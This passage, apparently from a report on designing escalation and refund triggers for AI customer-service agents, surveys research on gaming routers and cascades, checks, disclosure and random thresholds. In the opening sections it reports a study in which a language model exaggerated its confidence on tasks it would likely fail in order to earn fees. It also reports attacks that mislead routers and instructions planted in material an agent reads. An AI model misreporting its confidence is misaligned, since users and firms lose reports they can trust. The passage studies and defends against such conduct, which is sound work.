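Cascades are vulnerable too. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) cut the accuracy of cascades by up to 84.6% with one kind of attack and raised their cost by up to 148.9% with another. Attacks developed on one cascade also worked on others, though less well. They reduced accuracy by 17% to 21% in cascades of commercial models that the attackers could not inspect.

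Both teams tested ways to filter out manipulated queries. The RerouteGuard detector stopped every standard attack on the routers. It mistakenly flagged fewer than 2.5% of ordinary queries and about 4% of honest queries that were complex. Attackers who fully understood the detector and adapted to it still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. The strongest filter that Sun and colleagues tested blocked about 80% of attacks but also interfered with 45.5% of honest inputs.

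The attackers in both studies used software to search for text that would mislead the system. The results show that a determined attacker can greatly change an allocation rule's decisions, but they don't show how many ordinary customers would try this or succeed.

### When the agent or its provider misreports confidence

An agent's provider, like its users, may benefit when the agent's confidence is distorted. A provider such as Fin, which earns a fee only when its agent resolves an issue, earns more if the agent is confident enough to act. This incentive is a reason to check the confidence scores, but it doesn't show that any provider inflates them.

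*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent's incentive to exaggerate its confidence. A user can do a task herself or pay an agent to attempt it for less. The agent knows whether it will probably succeed, reports high or low confidence, and earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it then fails. The paper proves that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning that the agent could do better by departing from it. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after reporting high confidence, so the agent could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

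They also put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. Better calibration could not have prevented this, because the model already had the correct probability.

The incentive also made the model's confidence less reliable when it had to judge real mathematics questions for itself. Answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 86.8% of the time outside the game, but only 74.0% of the time in it. If each error costs $50 and a review costs $5, acting on those answers without review costs an average of $6.60 outside the game and $13 in it. A firm that trusted the 90% figure and skipped the reviews would lose money in both cases, but far more with the incentive.

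Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who believes the distorted reports loses 68% of what she would gain from delegating to an honest agent. Most of that loss (71%) would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports, because adjusting the threshold cannot separate good cases from bad ones once the agent reports high confidence for both.

The experiment stated the incentive explicitly, which a real customer service agent's instructions may not do. Training that rewards an agent for resolving cases could have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this.

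A provider might also want its model to look less certain than it is. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) considers providers that create artificial uncertainty and abuse the option to abstain. In customer service, a firm could use this to send unprofitable customers to a slow queue on the pretext of caution. The paper proposes a cryptographic proof that lets an auditor check the model's calibration on reference cases without seeing the model. The auditor can detect a distortion only if the reference cases include the kind of customer it affects.

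A firm that buys an agent should treat its stated confidence as a raw score and measure how often the agent is right at each level. Staff can do this by checking a sample of cases from each level, including cases that the agent closed. The firm should repeat the check when the provider changes the model or how it charges.

### What the defences cost

In tests by Montreuil and colleagues, robust training lowered accuracy by between almost nothing and 5.8 points. It also requires control of the rule that allocates cases. A firm that rents an agent usually lacks this control and has to rely on its provider.

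Requiring several confidence estimates to agree is easier to add, because the firm only needs to run more models or sample more answers. This multiplies the computation, and the benefit depends on whether the firm is worried about users who want to avoid review or users who want to reach a human. Suppose a manipulated message shifts any one estimate in the direction the user wants 30% of the time, independently of the others. If the agent may act only when two estimates are both confident, the success rate of users trying to avoid review falls from 30% to 9%. But users who want a human need to lower only one of the two estimates, so their success rate rises from 30% to 51%.

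Combining estimates that share weaknesses adds almost no protection. When Zhang and colleagues let their four routers decide by majority vote, attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time. A firm should combine estimates that use different information, such as a model that reads the conversation and a rule that reads the order history.

The firm can also base confidence on its own records and leave the user's text out of the estimate. Suppose staff review the agent's past decisions and find that it was right in 97% of duplicate-charge cases where the payment log showed two identical charges, but in only 82% of claims for damaged goods. With a threshold of 90%, the agent would act on the first type and escalate the second, however the customer described the problem. The trained model in *Act or Escalate?* followed such accuracy figures almost perfectly.

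Records help most when they give a definite answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search made agents more overconfident, while tools that run code and return a fixed result made them less so. A payment log that shows two identical charges is more like the code tools, while a folder of old emails about the customer is more like web search.

The main cost is checking past cases. Staff have to check roughly 400 decisions of each type to estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within 3 points, which costs $2,000 per type at $5 a review. The estimate is crude, because an unusual case gets the same confidence as every other case of its type. The method resists gaming only if the records determine the type. If the agent accepts a customer's word that a charge is a duplicate, the customer can choose the type that gets automatic approval.

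A firm that still wants to use the agent's own confidence estimate can let low confidence add a review without letting high confidence cancel one that the refund limit or the records require. A customer with a false claim would then gain nothing by making the agent more confident. A customer who wants a human could still lower the agent's confidence, so this design would lead to more needless escalations. *ROPE* (2026) applies the same idea to a different threat, in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. A language model adjusts the security rules for each task. Attacks succeeded up to 5.8% of the time when the model could either tighten or loosen the rules, but none succeeded with any of the four models tested when it could only tighten them.

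## Making false signals costly and checking claims

Most signals a trigger could use are harder to fake than a customer's tone but easier to fake than the firm's own payment log. A designer can rely more on the signals that are hard to fake, and can check some of the claims behind the easy ones to make faking them riskier.

### Ranking signals by what it takes to fake them

The table lists signals from easiest to hardest to fake. The order is inferred from what faking each signal requires, because the best measurements of this difficulty come from a different setting, phone use in Kenya.

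| Signal | What faking it takes | What it asks of an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, keywords or claimed urgency | Seconds of typing | Nothing |
| A detailed written account | Half an hour, or a minute with a language model | The same |
| A photograph of damage | A few minutes with an image generator | A minute |
| Account history | Months of real purchases, or the price of somebody else's account | Nothing from regular customers, but newcomers have none |
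| Delivery records | Interfering with the carrier's scans | Nothing, unless the carrier made a mistake |
| Returned goods | Giving up the goods, or sending a substitute that passes inspection | Packing and posting, which is pointless for spoiled food |

Photographs used to belong lower in the table, because a customer needed a damaged item to photograph. An account with a long history is expensive to build, but a cheat can reuse it. If the account costs $60 and the cheat makes ten false claims with it, each claim costs only $6. Returned goods are the most reliable signal because a cheat who sends the item back loses most of the gain, but this only works if somebody checks what is in the parcel.

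A useful signal takes a liar far more effort to produce than it takes an honest customer. Suppose a customer says that the shop sent the wrong item, and the agent asks for the item's barcode number. An honest customer can read it off the item in ten seconds, but a liar who received the right item would have to find the code of another product that the warehouse might plausibly have sent. Asking for a 500-word account instead would take the honest customer longer and give the liar little trouble.

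### Giving cheap signals less weight

Designers often deal with a signal that users can fake by leaving it out. This wastes information, because even a signal that some people fake can say something about the rest. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, work out how much weight to leave on it. With a single signal, their estimator has three steps:

1. The designer considers a rule of the form *α* + *βx*, where *x* is the behaviour she observes and *β* is the weight she gives it.
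2. She predicts how each person will respond. Someone whose natural behaviour is *n* pays ½*c*(*x* − *n*)² to show *x* instead, so small changes are cheap and large ones increasingly expensive. His best response is *x* = *n* + *β*/*c*. He moves further if the weight is high or the cost is low.
3. She chooses the *α* and *β* that minimise the average of (*y* − *α* − *β*(*n* + *β*/*c*))², where *y* is the correct decision for that person.

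An ordinary regression skips the second step and assumes that everyone will keep behaving naturally. With several signals, *β* becomes a list of weights and *c* a matrix of costs, but the reasoning is the same.

Easily faked signals do harm when some people can fake them much more easily than others, because a high score could then reflect either a high natural score or a talent for gaming. If *c* is the same for everybody, even if it is low, lowering *α* cancels the exaggeration, as raising the threshold did in the 0-to-10 example.

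A small example shows the size of the correction. Suppose natural behaviour matches the correct decision perfectly and has a variance of 1. The ease of manipulation, 1/*c*, also has a variance of 1 across people and is unrelated to the correct decision. The designer's average squared error is then (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴. Giving the signal full weight (*β* = 1) produces an error of 1, and so does ignoring it (*β* = 0). The best weight is about 0.59, which cuts the error to 0.29.

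To illustrate a severe case, Björkegren and colleagues also simulate a rule with three signals, in which the best predictor is the easiest to manipulate and half of people can manipulate signals at a tenth of the others' cost. An ordinary regression has an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people respond to it. Retraining on the manipulated data leads to the same kind of cycle as refitting a threshold, with the error swinging between roughly 1,500 and 4,200 in the early rounds. The robust rule has a much higher training error, 7.3, but its error in use is only 6.9.

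The correction can also increase a signal's weight. The method tends to do this when the people who deserve a favourable decision also find the signal easier to produce, as with the barcode of a wrongly delivered item.

### The experiment in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya score applicants partly by how they use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to exploit this. Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitated these lenders and gave it to 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, and the researchers paid participants each week through mobile money.

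In control weeks, the payment didn't depend on how people used their phones, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks, they gave each participant a randomly chosen incentive to change one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. They could then estimate the manipulation cost, *c*, from how much the behaviour changed, since the model predicts a change of *β*/*c*, where *β* is the incentive.

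The table uses these estimates to show what it would cost a typical participant to add ten of each thing in a week. Some of the estimates come from the online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026).

| Ten more per week | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 2 cents |
| Calls made | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 56 cents |
| Different people called during working hours | 85 cents |
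| Different people calling in during working hours | $3.34 |

Behaviours that needed someone else's cooperation were harder to change, which is also a reason to trust a courier's scan over a customer's statement. Complex patterns, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were harder still, though the highest estimates of difficulty show little more than that the incentives barely changed the behaviour. A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change his behaviour twice as easily as one at the 10th.

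How well a behaviour predicted a characteristic was a poor guide to how hard the behaviour was to fake. For example, average battery level was among the best predictors of the characteristics the researchers studied, but it was easy to manipulate.

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed they were a certain type of person, such as a high earner or an intelligent person. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a standard rule, trained with a common regression method called LASSO, or a robust one. They also randomised who saw the rule's weights, along with a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn.

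For example, the standard rule for guessing income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. The robust rule cut the deduction for texts by 73%, to 0.107 cents, but cut the amount added for calls by only 13%, to 0.542 cents. By the model's formula, a typical participant had reason to send 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule, but only 3 fewer under the robust rule.

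| Typical error in payments, all characteristics | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weights secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Weights disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

*The error is the root mean squared difference between what a rule paid and what the person's true characteristic warranted.*

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the same time limited the increase over the secret standard rule to 9.3%. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, gives about 8% instead of 9.3%. Disclosing the robust rule raised its own error by 11%. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a gap that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was 5% and could easily be due to chance.

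Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and pay rose smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold, so the percentages may not carry over to a refund agent. The order of steps does carry over. A firm would first measure what people do without incentives, then vary the incentives, and then set the weights. It can hardly pay its customers to invent complaints, but it may be able to ask people who know them how they would respond to incentives. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and staff at the centre that ran the study, how far Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. Their answers correlated only weakly (0.30) with the measured costs of changing each behaviour. The model predicts that an income rule built on these guesses would still achieve about four-fifths of the improvement that measured costs achieve. For intelligence,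 the guesses brought no improvement.

Participants broke no rule by changing how they used their phones, so the measured costs don't include the fear of getting caught. A firm can add that deterrent by checking claims.

### Random checks and penalties

Suppose a false claim brings a customer *G* if nobody checks it and costs him *L* if somebody does. If the chance of a check is *q*, he gains (1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L* on average. The claim isn't worth making once

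*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a false claim gains a user $40 when it succeeds and loses them $160 when it is caught, the firm has to check more than 20% of claims to make false ones unprofitable on average. If reviewers catch only 80% of the false claims they check, the figure rises to 25%.

Without a penalty, *L* is zero and the formula gives a check rate of 100%. A customer who faces a check on half of his false claims and loses nothing when caught still makes an average of $20 from each $40 attempt, and he can keep trying. The effort of making a claim deters him a little, but if he considers that effort a $2 cost, the firm still has to check more than 95% of claims to deter him. Checks without a penalty save the firm from paying the false claims it catches, but they do little to discourage further attempts.

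Shops can rarely fine a customer $160. They can withdraw automatic refunds or close the account, but these penalties deter a customer only as much as he values what he loses. A long-time customer may lose a lot, while someone who can open a new account in minutes, like the Hema customer who kept changing her phone number, loses almost nothing. If the account is worth only $10 to its owner, the shop has to check 80% of $40 claims to deter false ones.

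Penalties also fall on innocent people. Suppose the checks deter all cheating, so the next 1,000 claims, each for $40, are honest. Each check costs $4, and reviewers wrongly judge 5% of the claims they check to be false. The table shows the results at each penalty level when the firm checks just enough claims to deter cheating.

| Penalty | Claims checked | Cost of checks | Customers wrongly accused | Loss to each, with the refund | Total wrongful loss |
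|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | $4,000 | 50 | $40 | $2,000 |
| $40 | 50% | $2,000 | 25 | $80 | $2,000 |
| $160 | 20% | $800 | 10 | $200 | $2,000 |
| $360 | 10% | $400 | 5 | $400 | $2,000 |

A harsher penalty lets the firm spend less on checks but doesn't reduce the total amount honest customers wrongly lose. At the minimum rate of checking, the average wrongful loss per honest claim is always the reviewers' error rate times the size of the claim, here 5% of $40. The penalty only determines whether 50 people lose $40 each or 5 people lose $400 each. A firm that considers only its own costs will prefer the second, which is probably worse, since losing $400 and being called a fraud is more than ten times as bad as having to argue about $40.

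Everyone accused in this example is innocent, because the cheats have stopped making claims. Staff should therefore trust a failed check less as deterrence improves, but their experience of catching real cheats will incline them to trust it as much as before. One remedy is to refuse the refund after one failed check but withdraw automatic refunds only after two. If reviewers' mistakes are independent, an honest customer fails two checks in a row only 0.25% of the time. However, this remedy gives cheats one attempt without a penalty. It also does little for a customer whose building has an unreliable courier, because the same mistake will recur.

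Successful deterrence also makes the $800 spent on checks look like waste, because staff stop finding false claims. But the false claims will return if customers notice that the firm has stopped checking.

### Deciding which claims to check

Economists have studied checks like these as costly verification. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend considered an investor who can't see what a borrower has earned without paying for an audit. If the investor must audit a given report either always or never, the best contract sets a fixed repayment, and the investor audits only the borrowers who say they can't pay it. He therefore spends money checking only claims that would benefit the person making them. Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than certain ones, and the 20% rule saves on checks in the same way.

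Refund agents can follow the same principle. A customer who accepts a $3 replacement part would gain little from a false claim, so checking it wastes money. Checking becomes worthwhile if he then says that the replacement also broke and asks for cash.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a case closer to a queue for human staff. Several people want one item, and each knows how much the owner would benefit from giving it to him. The owner can check their claims but can't charge or fine anyone. The best rule names a favoured person and a threshold. The owner subtracts the cost of checking each person's claim from the value that person reports. If nobody else's result exceeds the threshold, the favoured person gets the item without a check. Otherwise the owner checks the person with the highest result and gives him the item if he told the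 truth.

A loose application to escalation would treat the next customer in the queue as the favoured person, who needs no check to keep her place. A customer who claims an emergency can go ahead of her only after staff briefly check his claim, for example by looking in his account for the fraud he describes. Because the check comes before the benefit, he gains nothing from a false claim and the firm doesn't need a penalty. This suits claims that staff can check in a minute, but not a person in danger, for whom even a short delay may be too long.

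Both models depend on the owner or investor keeping to the rule after announcing it. If a support team accepts emergency claims without checking them when it is busy, customers learn to make false ones.

### When waiting and forms sort people by need

Some firms make everyone who wants to escalate wait in a queue or fill in a long form. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that such ordeals, though they look wasteful, can improve a welfare programme if they discourage the people it isn't meant for. Those who need help most will put up with more to get it.

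The argument requires that people differ more in what they would gain than in what the ordeal costs them. Suppose a human's help is worth $30 to a customer with a serious problem and $6 to a pretender, and the wait is half an hour. If both value their time at $20 an hour, the wait costs each of them $10, so the customer with the problem stays and the pretender leaves.

Now suppose the customer with the problem is a nurse on shift, for whom an hour on hold costs $80, while the pretender has a free evening and values his time at $8 an hour. A half-hour wait costs her $40 and him $4, so she gives up and he gets through. The queue has sorted them by free time, just as a long form can sort people by reading ability and a phone menu can sort them by patience.

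Even when a wait sorts people correctly, it takes time from every honest customer without benefiting the firm. A modest hurdle combined with a check may be enough. Alatas and colleagues tested this in Indonesian villages in *Self-Targeting* (2016). When people had to apply for a cash transfer, the recipients were substantially poorer than when everyone who passed an asset test was enrolled. The researchers' model suggests that many better-off people didn't apply because they expected to fail the test. Making the application more burdensome didn't improve the targeting further.

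This suggests that an AI agent should use a short form whose answers the firm can verify. Making customers wait in a chat window does little to screen out false claims because they can do something else in the meantime, and filling in a form now takes almost no effort because language models can do it.

### When a language model writes the complaint

American consumer finance offers the best evidence on AI-written complaints, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes complaints along with the firms' responses. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran a detection program on 1,134,512 complaints filed between March 2015 and March 2024. The share rated at least 99% likely to be AI-written rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8%. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted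 Writing Across Society*, estimated the share of AI-assisted text across a whole body of complaints at 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024. Shin and colleagues' strict cut-off probably explains much of the difference. The data in both studies end more than two years ago, and the share is probably higher now.

Complaints probably written by AI won some form of relief 49.3% of the time, compared with 39.9% for those probably written by people. The two groups may have had different problems, so Shin and colleagues also estimated the effect of AI use from two facts about each complainant's area, internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use, but neither had predicted relief before ChatGPT existed. If they affect relief only through AI use, using AI raised the chance of relief by an estimated 6.9 percentage points.

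They then tested whether presentation alone could have this effect. ChatGPT edited 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. On a seven-point scale, 301 people rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, and the edited versions scored 0.31 points higher. Among 303 people who had worked in finance, the difference was 0.32. In a third experiment, which used new complaints and kept the edited versions the same length as the originals, the difference was 0.17.

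Gaming may have become easier, because a well-organised, formal complaint no longer shows that its author spent time on it. Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, describes the effect of AI on the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, where he is chief operating officer. In a small sample of cases, up to a third of the replies to its initial assessments appeared to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted. Some of these replies cited laws or past decisions that didn't exist, and staff spent considerable time checking them. In the most extreme cases, paid representatives answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages.

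InternetUA's *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (September 2026) also reports growing volume. Complaints to England's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 last year, and complaints to the American bureau rose fivefold over the same period. The article describes researcher Chris Schmitz's study of 84 possible cases of AI flooding public services, most of which follow this pattern. Schmitz doesn't claim that AI caused the increases.

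Alternatively, people who write poorly may now be getting a fairer hearing. Shin and colleagues found that early AI use was highest in areas where more residents speak another language at home. Their model also suggests that people who turned to AI would otherwise have been less likely to win relief. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI-assisted text in areas with less education (19.9% compared with 17.4%). But rural areas had less than urban ones, so the help doesn't reach everyone. Harris also says that AI helps some vulnerable people explain complicated experiences.

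The editing experiments favour the second reading for complaints whose facts are true. If the same facts earn more money when rewritten, the firm was already rewarding good writing, and good writers had an advantage before language models existed. We can't tell from the relief figures whether the extra successes were deserved, because relief is a poor measure of merit. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) finds that the bank a customer complains about predicts the outcome much better than the detailed type of problem does.

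Humans probably made most of those decisions. An AI agent may respond less to style and more to what the customer asserts. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two GPT models and a third system called Jev choose remedies for financial complaints, each rewritten in 36 styles that imitated people of different ages, places, education and social status. The systems responded 49 to 387 times as strongly to changes in relevant facts as to the largest difference between styles. The main factual change added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, and none of the systems could check whether the error had happened.

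A customer who wants to deceive such an agent therefore gains little by polishing his prose and much more by inventing a documented error, which a language model can help him describe convincingly. Trying to detect AI-written messages would be a poor defence, because it would penalise honest people who needed help writing and miss liars who wrote their own messages.

Firms can remove much of the remaining effect of style by having a model rewrite every complaint in the same plain language before the agent decides. When Priest tried this, GPT-4o-mini responded to facts 99% as strongly as before, and most of the gap in how it treated educated and less educated styles disappeared. In Jev, however, the rewriting reversed two of the differences between styles, and neither system became detectably more consistent across wordings.

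Shin and colleagues suggest building writing help into the complaint form so that everyone has it. An agent that asks about the problem before a transfer already gives much of this help. Customers with honest claims about things that leave no record, such as a rude delivery driver or a promise made over the phone, gain the least from these questions, because the firm can't check their answers and their accounts now look the same as everyone else's.

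## Deciding how much of the rule to disclose

A firm also has to decide how much to tell customers about its triggers. It can publish the whole rule, as Fin does with its default triggers, publish only part of it, or keep it secret. A firm that publishes part of the rule might say that the agent pays small refunds automatically, but not what the limit is. It can also make the rule partly random, so that even a customer who knows how it works can't be sure of the outcome.

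Keeping the threshold secret prevents customers from aiming at it precisely, but they still guess, and their wrong guesses can cause more errors than accurate gaming would.

### When secrecy raises the error

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls this effect the price of opacity. It is the rule's error when users respond to their guess about the rule, minus its error when they respond to the rule itself. If the difference is positive, the firm would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

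In the 0-to-10 example, cases at 7 or above need a human, and users will exaggerate by up to 3 points to reach one. If every user games the rule, a published threshold of 10 makes no errors. If the firm keeps that threshold secret and users guess 9.5, those who need a human exaggerate only to 9.5, so the firm misses all of them, which is 30% of cases. The firm would miss the same 30% if users guessed 9.9, although only 1% of users have a true need between 9.9 and 10.

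The table compares this threshold with one of 7, which the firm has not raised to allow for gaming.

| | Threshold of 7 | Threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Users know the threshold | 30% needless | No errors |
| Users guess half a point too low | No errors | 30% missed |
| Users guess half a point too high | 25% needless | 5% missed |
| Users don't exaggerate at all | No errors | 30% missed |

*Errors as a share of all cases. Users can present a need above 10.*

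A raised threshold works only if people who need a human exaggerate by the right amount, which they can't do reliably if the threshold is secret. With the lower threshold, secrecy hinders only people who should not get through. A firm should therefore publish the threshold if it raises it, and otherwise keep it secret.

Ghalme and colleagues also give a general condition under which secrecy is certain to raise the total error. This happens when secrecy changes the outcome for more than twice as many users as the published rule gets wrong. If the published rule gets 5% of users wrong, the threshold is 10% of users, and below it secrecy may help or harm. Everyone whose outcome changes would have got the favourable decision if they had known the rule. Refusing those who deserved it is a new error, while refusing the rest corrects an error the published rule would have made. These corrections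 can't outnumber the published rule's errors, so above the threshold they must make up less than half of the changed outcomes, and the new errors outnumber them.

The model assumes that users infer the rule from a sample of past cases and their outcomes, and that the firm doesn't know what they have inferred. Ghalme and colleagues tested it with simulated applicants on 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper. Secrecy raised the error by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and by about 4 when each had seen 4,096. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her original application, but the lender had refused most of her contacts, so she wrongly concluded that she had to change it, and was refused as a result.

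The Kenyan phone experiment found the opposite with real participants. Disclosure raised the error of even the robust rule by 11%, possibly because the rule was new and nobody had yet worked it out. If so, secrecy may protect a new trigger only until customers work it out by trial and error.

### Publishing part of the rule

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies the options between full disclosure and silence. In its model, users share a belief about which rules the firm might be using and how likely each one is. The firm can rule out some of these possibilities but can't lie. Users then choose the action with the highest chance of success minus manipulation cost.

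In one of their examples, with the numbers multiplied by ten, half of users have a need of 0 and should stay with the agent, and the other half have a need of 4 and should reach a human. Reaching a human gives any user a payoff of 10, and each point of exaggeration reduces a user's payoff by 1. The threshold is 5, but users think there is a 20% chance that it is 1, a 10% chance that it is 5 and a 70% chance that it is 7.

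| What the firm says | Users with a need of 0 present | Users with a need of 4 present | Who reaches a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The threshold is 5" | 5 | 5 | Everyone |
| Nothing | 7 | 7 | Everyone |
| "The threshold is not 7" | 1 | 5 | Only those who need one |

After the partial announcement, users think the threshold is twice as likely to be 1 as 5. A user with a need of 0 can get a two-thirds chance of escalation by exaggerating by one point. If he went on to 5, he would lose 4 more and gain only 3.3 from the extra one-third chance, so he stops at 1 and fails because the threshold is actually 5. A user with a need of 4 can reach 5 by exaggerating by one point, so she does and is certain to get through.

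The announcement is true, but it works only because users still think the threshold might be 1. To copy this approach, a firm would have to know its customers' beliefs, and those beliefs would have to persist after the customers' first few attempts. Even if the firm knows the beliefs, finding the best announcement is NP-hard when they can take any form. Cohen and colleagues give an efficient method for when users consider every threshold on a list equally likely.

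Their results on the two kinds of error are more useful for design. When the firm's threshold is at or above the correct cut-off, publishing it leads to the fewest wrongful refusals of any truthful announcement. Publishing leads to at least as many wrongful acceptances as saying nothing, and a partial announcement may lead to fewer than either.

When a trigger gives users access to a human, a wrongful refusal is a missed escalation, so a firm that mainly wants to avoid missed escalations should publish the trigger. With automatic refunds, a wrongful acceptance is a false claim that the agent pays, so the firm has more reason to keep the limit secret. The secret may not last, but keeping it does little harm to honest customers.

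Vagueness can even remove the incentive to exaggerate. In the 0-to-10 example, reaching a human adds 6 to a user's payoff and each point of exaggeration subtracts 2. Suppose users think the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. Exaggerating by one point then adds at most 1/3 to their chance of reaching a human, which is worth 2, so they gain nothing. The firm can use a threshold of 7 and make no errors until somebody discovers it.

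### Changing a secret rule

A firm might respond to such discoveries by changing its secret rule often. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) shows how this can backfire. In its model, users arrive one at a time. They know the earlier rules but not the current one, and they respond to a weighted average of the earlier rules. Each step further into the past multiplies a rule's weight by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, so users with a high *γ* have long memories. After each case, the firm learns the correct decision and can change its rule.

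Hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes in the worst case by about 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 if *γ* is 0.9. In other settings, the multiplier is the largest number of kinds of user who can all present themselves in the same way. The extra mistakes occur because old rules still influence users after the firm has dropped them. In one example, a firm that publishes its rules finds the perfect one after a single mistake. If it hides them, it can find the same rule but keeps making mistakes until users have forgotten the earlier ones.

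Shao and colleagues therefore propose that a secretive firm change its rule only after a run of mistakes, 12 of them if *γ* is 0.9. A firm gains little from secrecy in their model, because they assume that some rule would make no mistakes if users knew it. They also count mistakes for the worst possible order of arrivals, so the multiplier doesn't predict what an ordinary firm would experience. Still, it is plausible that if a firm moves its refund limit or changes which problems go to staff, honest customers who learned the old rule will present their cases wrongly unless the firm tells them about the change.

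### Random thresholds

A random threshold keeps customers uncertain even after the firm has published how it works. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, illustrate the benefit with a population in which half of people are qualified. The others can imitate them, but doing so takes effort equal to half the value of acceptance. Any fixed rule is right only 50% of the time, because it ends up accepting everyone or rejecting everyone. If the rule instead accepts everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't, imitation raises an unqualified person's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That gain only offsets the effort, so unqualified people don't imitate, and accuracy rises to 75%.

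They also prove a more general result. If the designer counts both errors and the effort that qualified people spend on manipulation as losses, then under standard assumptions about how much effort manipulation takes, there is always an optimal rule that nobody has a reason to game. Under such a rule, the chance of acceptance has to rise slowly enough that the benefit of exaggerating never exceeds the effort it takes.

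In the 0-to-10 example, the firm could draw a new threshold at random between 5.5 and 8.5 for each case. This gives users the same odds as the vague announcement did, so they have no reason to exaggerate, even though they can now know everything about the rule except the result of the draw. But the draw also escalates 3.75% of cases needlessly and misses another 3.75%.

The random threshold's total error stays at 7.5% however many users are willing to game the trigger, while the error of a fixed, published threshold depends on how many do. A fixed threshold of 7 does worse than the random one when more than a quarter of users game it, and a fixed threshold of 10 does worse when fewer than three-quarters do. A designer who doesn't know how many users game her trigger could reasonably prefer the random threshold.

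The obvious objection to randomizing escalation is that it treats like cases differently. Two customers with a need of 7 each have a 50% chance of reaching a human, and if only one gets through, the other has a fair complaint. Braverman and Garg acknowledge that the law may require identical outcomes for identical applicants. Random checks of claims are easier to defend, because an honest customer who passes the check still gets her refund.

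The firm can answer part of the objection by drawing the threshold at random from between 4 and 7 instead. Everyone who needs a human then gets one, and the draw affects only which other customers also get one. Users still have no reason to exaggerate. Needless escalations make up 15% of cases, half as many as under a fixed threshold of 7 that everyone games.

Two other problems are harder to fix. First, once nobody exaggerates, the firm can see every customer's true need, and a fixed threshold of 7 would serve it better. If customers expect it to switch, they start exaggerating again. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one has this weakness, so the firm has to commit to following the draw. Second, customers can try again, and someone with a 50% chance on each new draw has an 87.5% chance of succeeding within three attempts. The firm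 therefore has to keep one draw for the whole case and recognise the case when the customer opens a new chat.

Braverman and Garg suggest avoiding the first problem by adding noise to what the firm observes and leaving the decision rule fixed. It is easier for a firm to commit to noisier observations, for example by restricting the information it collects, than to promise to ignore information it already has. In some of their examples, the noise makes the best fixed rule more accurate.

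### Laws on access to a human

Legislators are starting to limit these choices. If users have a right to reach a human, designers can't let a secret or random trigger decide whether a plain request for one is granted.

New York City proposed a right to a human agent in October 2026. Firms would have to disclose that a system is automated, let customers talk to a person instead, and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner", according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). The system could not keep sending people to menus that don't answer their questions. *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, from the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, explains that a firm that failed to disclose the automation at the start would commit a deceptive trade practice. The city calls the proposal the first of its kind in the country, although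 California's right to a human agent takes effect in January 2027.

Accounts of the proposal differ on whether the right to reach a human depends on the chatbot failing. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a duty to connect people quickly if the chatbot can't fulfil their request. If the right depended on failure, customers would have a reason to make the chatbot fail. Sundaram describes an option that doesn't depend on failure, so customers would have nothing to fake. Davy (2026), in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*, similarly mentions "a simple way to reach a human representative".

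Spain already has a customer service law, Law 10/2025, which parliament passed in December 2025. It covers large firms and providers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications. It bars them from relying on automated service alone and lets callers ask for a person. The law also sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. Firms have until late December 2026 to adapt.

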